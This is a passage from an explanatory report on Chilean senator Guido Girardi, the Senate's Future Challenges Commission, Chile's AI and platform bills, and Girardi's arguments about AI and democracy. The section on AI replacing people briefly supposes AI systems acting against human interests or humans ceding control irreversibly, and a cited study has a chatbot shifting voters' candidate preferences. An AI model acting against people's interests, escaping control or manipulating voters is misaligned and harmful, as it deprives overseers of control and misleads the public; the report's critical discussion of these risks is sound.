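President José Antonio Kast took office in March 2026. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill "incongruous" and planned to replace the whole text, looking to the United States and Singapore for models that encourage investment, according to Ex-Ante's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). The new version would have no risk categories. Lincolao argued that Chile did not have to choose between innovation and safety and should allow experiments at every level, as Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported.

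The experts Corvalán consulted for *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026) thought the difficulty would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. For example, if a hospital wanted to use AI to decide which patients to see first, Boric's bill would probably require the hospital and its supplier to meet the duties for high-risk systems from the start. Under a law without risk categories, they could begin sooner, but a patient whom the system wrongly placed at the end of the queue might have to seek a remedy in health law or in the courts.

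The commission waited for the government's text, but it did not arrive. In early November the senators voted without it and unanimously approved the idea of legislating, which made the bill ready for a first debate on the Senate floor. They provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments.

Part of the delay came from inside the government. Officials in the Finance Ministry, in the ministry that manages the government's bills, and on the President's team of advisers objected to Lincolao's draft on technical, legal and fiscal grounds, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA abrió nuevo* (2026). One dispute was over a tax break that would have let technology firms deduct the full cost of their investments early.

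The government submitted its replacement text for the AI bill on 4 December, the deadline. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) described it as a framework law that lets people develop and use AI without prior authorisation, concentrates on the state's use of AI and leaves penalties to other laws. Tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works were left for later debate.

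In early December 2026, the Senate had a bill with unanimous support in committee and a government amendment that would remove most of what made it a regulatory bill. The November vote did not settle this conflict, because a senator who approves the idea of legislating agrees only that Chile should have an AI law.

The 2021 platforms bill (14.561-19) would have lapsed by now under the two-year rule for committees, unless the commission acted on it after the Supreme Court's report of April 2022. Other senators have started again with a narrower proposal. In October 2026 Miguel Ángel Calisto, Karol Cariola and three colleagues introduced a motion on children's use of social media, according to Senado de Chile's *Presentan moción para regular plataformas digitales y proteger a menores de edad* (2026).

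The motion would bar children under 14 from having accounts unless a parent gave verifiable consent and had tools to supervise them. Platforms would have to check users' ages and design their services with children's safety in mind. Because the motion regulates who may have an account rather than what people may post, it avoids the hardest problem in the 2021 bill, which was deciding what a platform may delete.

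None of the motion's five authors was a member of the commission in November 2026, whereas the neurorights and platforms bills had come from its own members. Of the five members at that time (Edwards, Daniella Cicardini, Ricardo Celis, Luciano Cruz-Coke and Manuel José Ossandón), only Cruz-Coke had belonged to the commission in 2024.

This is a better test of how far the commission depended on Girardi than the years under his former colleagues. The commission can clearly work without him. Its members agreed on a vote across party lines, and other senators' technology bills now go to it routinely. But its habit of choosing a subject early and writing the first law on it seems to have faded. The AI bill came from one government and its replacement from another, and the motion on children came from outside the commission.

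Some of the change would probably have happened even if Girardi had stayed. In 2020 few other politicians in Chile were interested in brain data, so the commission could act alone. By 2026 governments had their own plans for AI, and senators could not have proposed a publicly funded regulator themselves.

### The foundation and Congreso Futuro

Girardi is executive vice-president of Fundación Encuentros del Futuro, whose president in January 2023 was Daniel Fernández. The foundation organises Congreso Futuro with the Senate, which takes part through the Future Challenges Commission. The science ministry, the Chamber of Deputies, the Chilean Academy of Sciences and the universities support the forum, according to Marca Chile's *The Future is closer... NOW WHAT DO WE DO?*.

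Much of the money comes from business. In an entry for a communications award, Premios Eikon's *Fundación Encuentros del Futuro* (2019), the foundation said it worked year-round to find companies to finance the forum and media partners to promote it. It also said the work would have made no sense if it had pleased only an elite.

An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the Senate committee lending its authority to an event partly funded by companies also examines bills on AI and digital platforms. A sponsor with an interest in those bills would gain access to the senators who work on them, even if it never asked for a change to the programme. Involving many universities and senators from different parties makes it harder for one company to steer the forum, but it does not replace publishing who pays and how much.

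Girardi remained the public face of the event. In January 2024 he presented the thirteenth edition, which centred on artificial intelligence, with Rincón, the commission's chair. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Autoridades y expositores compartieron las primicias de Congreso Futuro 2024* (2024) called him "senator" almost two years after he left the Senate.

The 2026 edition opened on 12 January with a day on human rights and the ideas behind them, according to the programme of Congreso Futuro (2026). The forum drew more than 65,000 people in person and featured 120 expert speakers, including three Nobel laureates, according to Marca Chile's *Guido Girardi* (2026). Press reports put attendance at about 45,000 in January 2019, so the audience apparently grew by more than 40 per cent in seven years. Marca Chile promotes the country's image abroad and has taken part in the forum's events, so its attendance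 figure probably came from the organisers.

The congress also has a version for teenagers, Congreso Jóvenes Futuro. Its seventh edition, in August 2026, reached more than 3,000 people in person and online with workshops and live podcasts on subjects such as mental health and the future of work, according to Senado de Chile's *Congreso Jóvenes Futuro 2026* (2026).

Girardi has tried to take the model to other countries, and the Chilean news site El Mostrador wrote about this ambition as early as January 2019. He told Marca Chile in 2026 that the organisers had gone to Bolivia, held a version in Spain, which the King attended, with the Ibero-American General Secretariat, and worked with Morocco's parliament and universities on another. He also said that UNESCO wanted the forum to become an international model. What he described was closer to single events abroad than to yearly forums tied to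 a parliament, which are harder to establish.

The term limit that removed Girardi from the Senate does not apply to a private foundation, and he has kept a leading role in the forum that made the commission known. The commission itself has had at least four chairs since March 2022. The forum has grown since then, which shows that it did not need Girardi to be a senator, but whether it could do without him is untested because he never left it.

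## What Girardi argues about AI, platforms and democracy

Girardi's technology bills and his work on Congreso Futuro rest on an argument he developed in stages. He began by arguing that institutions designed for the industrial age are too slow for the digital one. By 2021 he was arguing that digital platforms hold the kind of power that oil once gave. In 2026 he warned that AI could replace human beings and that an influential group in Silicon Valley wants to get rid of democracy.

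### Slow institutions

Girardi dates the first idea to 2011, though he gave his fullest account of it ten years later. He told CILAC that schools, health services, companies and political parties all followed the top-down design of the second Industrial Revolution. In his view, democracy should produce "collaborative intelligence" about people's problems, and hierarchies no longer did this well. He also said politicians neglected the long term because "the future does not vote".

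He supported this by comparing nerve impulses, which travel at 120 metres per second, with signals in electronic devices, which travel at 300 million metres per second, or 2.5 million times faster. The figures are about right as upper limits, but they have little to do with why parliaments are slow. A bill takes months because people hold hearings, disagree and vote. Some of that time is useful. During the neurorights hearings, for example, outside specialists found real faults in the texts.

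Chile's experience with neurorights supports part of his argument, since the detailed bill stalled in Congress for years. But the Supreme Court, itself an old institution, ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's brain data less than two years after the constitutional reform. Perhaps the problem is worse for legislators who try to write detailed rules for a changing product than for judges who apply a broad principle to one case.

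### Platforms, attention and data

In the 2021 interview, Girardi called data the oil of the twenty-first century and algorithms its engines. Platforms compete for people's attention, he said, because attention produces data, which they use to predict and change what people do. Unlike oil, which is used up when burned, data accumulate, and the algorithms keep improving. So whoever manages the data holds the power, and he called the platforms "a new empire". The neurorights reform and the platforms bill were his attempts to limit that power.

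Girardi exaggerated some details. He said that private platforms now reached Mars instead of NASA. NASA had landed its Perseverance rover there seven months earlier, and no company had yet done so. He also said that Google and Facebook "win all the Nobel Prizes", which was false in 2021, although two Google DeepMind researchers shared the chemistry prize in 2024.

By June 2026 he was saying that people lived in an age of "neuropopulism", his name for the political effect (CNN Chile, *La derecha está enganchando con la amígdala de la gente*, 2026). In his account, platforms amplify violent, extreme and threatening posts because these hold attention. Constant fear activates the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in responding to threats, which switches off the prefrontal cortex, which we use for reasoning. The radical right then wins votes from frightened people. Polarisation also ends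 conversation between opponents, and he thinks liberal democracies die without such conversation.

The business model he describes is real, but its effect on politics is harder to show. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some American Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). These users spent less time on the platforms but did not become measurably less polarised. This is awkward for Girardi, whose platforms bill would have required some platforms to offer a chronological feed.

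A later experiment supports Girardi's argument better. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, moved hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in people's X feeds for ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had the opposite effect. This suggests that what a feed amplifies can affect how people feel about their opponents, but a two-point shift falls far short of showing that feeds switch off people's reason.

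Girardi's example also includes television, where he said he sees crime and fear whenever he turns it on, but recommendation algorithms don't choose the evening news. As a centre-left politician, he has a reason to prefer the explanation that the right wins by exploiting fear. Voters may simply be worried about crime or unhappy with the previous government.

### Cambridge Analytica

Girardi told CILAC in 2021 that people no longer decided for themselves whom to vote for. He called Cambridge Analytica the clearest example, "with Brexit and the American elections". The British political consultancy had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most without their consent.

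The evidence does not support him on Brexit. Elizabeth Denham, then the British Information Commissioner, told Parliament in October 2020 that her investigation had found that the firm was not significantly involved in the referendum campaign, apart from some early work with data from the UK Independence Party. She also found that its methods were mostly common ones and that its own staff doubted how well they worked.

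Donald Trump's 2016 campaign hired Cambridge Analytica, but that doesn't show that the firm changed the result. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on American voters' choice of candidate. To change the result, Cambridge Analytica would have had to do much better than ordinary campaigns, and nobody has shown that it did. The scandal is good evidence that a company could misuse people's data on a huge scale, which is enough reason for regulation even if the firm didn't change votes.

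Newer technology may make the worry more reasonable than it was in 2021. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for a presidential candidate. A chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The experiment measured survey answers, not votes, and people in a real campaign can close the chat. Even so, the study is better evidence for Girardi's concern than Cambridge Analytica is.

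### AI as a replacement for people

In *Recuperar la tecnología que nos hizo humanos*, a column of 30 June 2026 for Chile's public broadcaster, Girardi (2026) argues that earlier technologies increased human abilities without replacing people. A hammer, for example, multiplied people's strength but always remained a hammer, under their control. He argues that AI could displace people because it can learn and evolve by itself. The two great risks he names are institutional obsolescence and, at a deeper level, the replacement of the human being.

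Girardi uses "replacement" to mean at least three things, which are machines doing people's jobs, machines making decisions that people used to make, and machines bringing our species to an end. In 2021 he was talking about decisions when he complained that people let Waze choose their route and Tinder choose their partners. In the column he was talking about the end of our species, and compared our position to that of *Homo erectus* before modern humans.

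These need separate arguments. Earlier machines also replaced people in the first sense, as power looms did hand weavers, so AI is less of a break with the past than the hammer example suggests. The second is often harmless and easy to reverse, since a driver can ignore the app. The third would be new, but it would require AI systems to act against people's interests, or people to hand over so much control that they could not take it back. Girardi does not explain how either would happen.

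Girardi is right that a system able to learn differs from a hammer. But his phrase "evolve by itself" goes too far for the AI of 2026, because companies still decide which models to train and release, even though AI now does much of the work. This matters to his politics because a government can regulate a company's decisions more easily than evolution. In a 2 December interview for Radio Infinita's *Mirada Infinita* (2026), Girardi was still discussing how fast AI is advancing and how radically it could transform society.

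### The Dark Enlightenment

Girardi thinks some people want this replacement. The Dark Enlightenment, also called neoreaction, is an anti-democratic current whose best-known writers are Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer, and Nick Land, a British philosopher. Yarvin has argued since 2007 for running a state like a company, under a chief executive whom ordinary voters could not remove. Land gave the current its name in a 2012 essay.

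The name "Dark Enlightenment" refers to the European Enlightenment, which replaced the divine right of kings with the sovereignty of the people, as Sur's *La ilustración oscura o el perverso guión de la derecha norteamericana* recounts. Girardi defines the Dark Enlightenment as an ideology at the heart of Silicon Valley that deliberately fights Enlightenment values to reach a "posthumanity". This definition fits Land, who has long welcomed the idea of technology escaping human control, better than Yarvin, who writes mostly about government.

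Girardi's main example is Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. He told CNN Chile that in *Zero to One*, a book about starting companies, Thiel calls freedom the enemy of democracy and concludes that there should be no democracy. Girardi was probably thinking instead of Thiel's 2009 essay *The Education of a Libertarian*, in which Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." Thiel later added that no class of people should lose the vote.

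Girardi cites the wrong book and overstates the conclusion, but the hostility to democracy he describes is real. Thiel's venture capital firm also invested in Yarvin's software company. Fundação FHC's *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures think the era of democracy is over. It is much less clear how many people in the industry agree with them. A company can resist regulation to make money without believing any theory about the end of humanity.

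### Six risks, and a disagreement about the cause

Girardi brought these ideas together in an essay, "¿Podrá la democracia sobrevivir a la inteligencia artificial?" (Can democracy survive artificial intelligence?), for a book from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Social Democrats. The Bolivian researcher Cristian León Coronado, in *Los algoritmos que sueñan con la democracia*, replied to him in the same book. The reply mentions Albania's AI "minister", appointed in September 2025, so it dates from then or later. León Coronado summarises Girardi's risks as follows:

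1. Institutions become obsolete because technology moves faster than they do.
2. Companies and governments fight over the extraction of data.
3. Algorithmic bubbles polarise people and fragment their thinking.
4. AI systems take the place of people.
5. Technology has deep effects on how younger generations think.
6. Ultra-libertarian doctrines seek to replace democratic government with the rule of the market.

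León Coronado accepts all six but thinks Girardi has put the wrong one first. He sees slow institutions as a symptom and private control of the digital world as the main cause. He points out that people were already calling democratic institutions outdated in 2011, when protesters in the Arab Spring organised through social media. Reformers proposed open government and online participation. Two years later Edward Snowden revealed how well the same networks served surveillance. Institutions that tried to modernise relied on systems that companies had built for control and profit, so greater speed would not have helped them much.

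In León Coronado's account, a few companies own closed platforms and charge others for being visible on them, as feudal lords charged for the use of land. They need weak regulation to keep this position, so they seek political power, and he thinks they found it in their alliance with Trump's second administration. He calls the result "techno-authoritarianism" and argues that it could destroy democracy, which AI would not do by itself.

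Girardi had granted much of this in 2021, when he said that science and technology become very dangerous in the hands of business interests and that people should not naively hand power to the platforms. He called climate change a political problem, not a technological one, because a few large countries would not cut their emissions. The two men agree on who holds the power but disagree about whether a faster and better-informed state could take some of it back.

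In 2020, in a case that Fundação FHC mentions, a British algorithm for grading school students marked down many from working-class backgrounds. Protests followed, and the government dropped the results four days after publishing them. It could act that quickly because a public regulator had designed the system, which supports León Coronado's argument. But some universities had already given away places by then, so speed mattered as well.

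The Chilean AI bill fits León Coronado's view a little better. Kast's government was slow to replace Boric's text partly because its officials disagreed about what they wanted, and earlier advice from rectors and scientists would not have settled that disagreement. But private control can't explain everything. In 2020 no powerful company was fighting over brain data in Chile, and the detailed neurorights bill still stalled.

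### The forecasts of 2021

Girardi made four numerical claims in the CILAC interview:

- AI was improving 100 times from one year to the next.
- Memory capacity was doubling every 18 months.
- In ten years, with quantum computing, memory would double every second and AI would become a million times more powerful in a year.
- In 2045 AI would be a billion times more powerful than all human beings combined.

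Memory could not double every second for long. Starting from one terabyte, about what an ordinary laptop can store, we would have 1,024 terabytes after ten seconds and more than a billion billion after a minute. In less than four minutes we would need more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Quantum computers would not help, because reading out a set of quantum bits gives at most the same number of ordinary bits. Doubling every 18 months, which he gave as the current pace, multiplies memory by about 100 in ten years.

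The figure of 100 times a year is harder to test because Girardi did not say what was improving. In *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, Sevilla and Roldán (2024) measured the computing power that companies use to train leading models. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI (September 2026) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold fall takes a little under two years.

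Some individual cases come close to his number. Epoch AI found that the price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year. But this is a fall in the price of the same ability, so it doesn't show that models became more intelligent by the same factor.

The 2045 forecast closely resembles one by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. Kurzweil was comparing calculations per second, using a rough estimate for the brain. Doing a billion times more calculations need not make a machine a billion times better at running a country or curing a disease. Nobody can call the forecast wrong yet, since 2045 is still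 far off, but it has no clear meaning without a unit of measurement.

Girardi's general warning does not depend on any of these numbers, and it looks much better in late 2026. Advice in 2021 to expect gradual change would have prepared Chilean senators badly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, and the best agent did 2.5% of them at least as well as a human professional. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for the company's new model. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reported that an internal Anthropic model had settled the problem that month, after mathematicians had failed to for decades, and that computer proof checkers had accepted a formal version of the argument.

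There is also evidence that human organisations struggle to keep up with AI. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reported on a review of Anthropic's public list of software flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. AI had made finding flaws much faster, but repairing them still depended on people with limited time. This is close to what Girardi means by obsolescence, although software maintainers do not really form an industrial-age hierarchy.

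### What he wants done

Girardi wrote in his June column that the task is to put AI at the service of humanity. He does not want to stop it. To do this, he wants universities, intellectuals and public institutions to rebuild a shared "ecosystem" that can think about the future, because he thinks politicians lack the skills to do it alone. He also wants society to decide now which parts of being human it wants to keep, citing Pope Leo XIV's call to recover humanism.

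In Marca Chile's *Congreso Futuro democratizes knowledge and serves as a barometer of the future* (2026), Girardi praised LatamGPT, a language model for Latin America coordinated by Chile's national AI centre, as proof of what scientific institutions can do together. He wants Chile to use AI in fields where it has natural advantages, such as mining, energy, food from the sea and astronomy. He also thinks the country has ideal conditions for large data centres.

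LatamGPT could address part of his worry about platforms. Chilean public services could use a regional model without depending entirely on an American company, and researchers could examine how it treats local history or indigenous languages. But people would have to choose it over much stronger commercial models, and it would not change social networks that profit from anger.

Data centres fit less well with his argument. If Google builds one near Santiago, Chile gains investment and some control over the building, its electricity and its water, but Google still decides what the algorithms do. By Girardi's reasoning, power belongs to whoever manages the data, wherever the servers are. Conditions for data centres are also not ideal everywhere in Chile. In 2024 Google abandoned its original design for one in Cerrillos, in Santiago, after an environmental court told the authorities to reconsider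 its effect on the local aquifer, taking climate change into account.

The larger mismatch is between his remedies and the danger of replacement. Bringing rectors and senators together is a sensible response to politicians who don't understand technology. But if AI might end humanity as we know it, someone must be able to block a dangerous system, and a forum cannot do that. Girardi calls for firm ethical decisions but does not specify what developers should be forbidden to build, who would check, or what penalty a company would face for building it anyway. His neurorights and platforms bills at least included prohibitions that courts could enforce.

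Chile could not impose such limits alone, because the companies that build the most powerful models are based in other countries. Girardi faced the same difficulty with climate change in 2021, and he argued that everyone else had to unite against the biggest polluters. The same approach to AI would mean an international agreement on the most dangerous systems, but he did not propose one in his June column or in the interviews with CNN Chile and Marca Chile.
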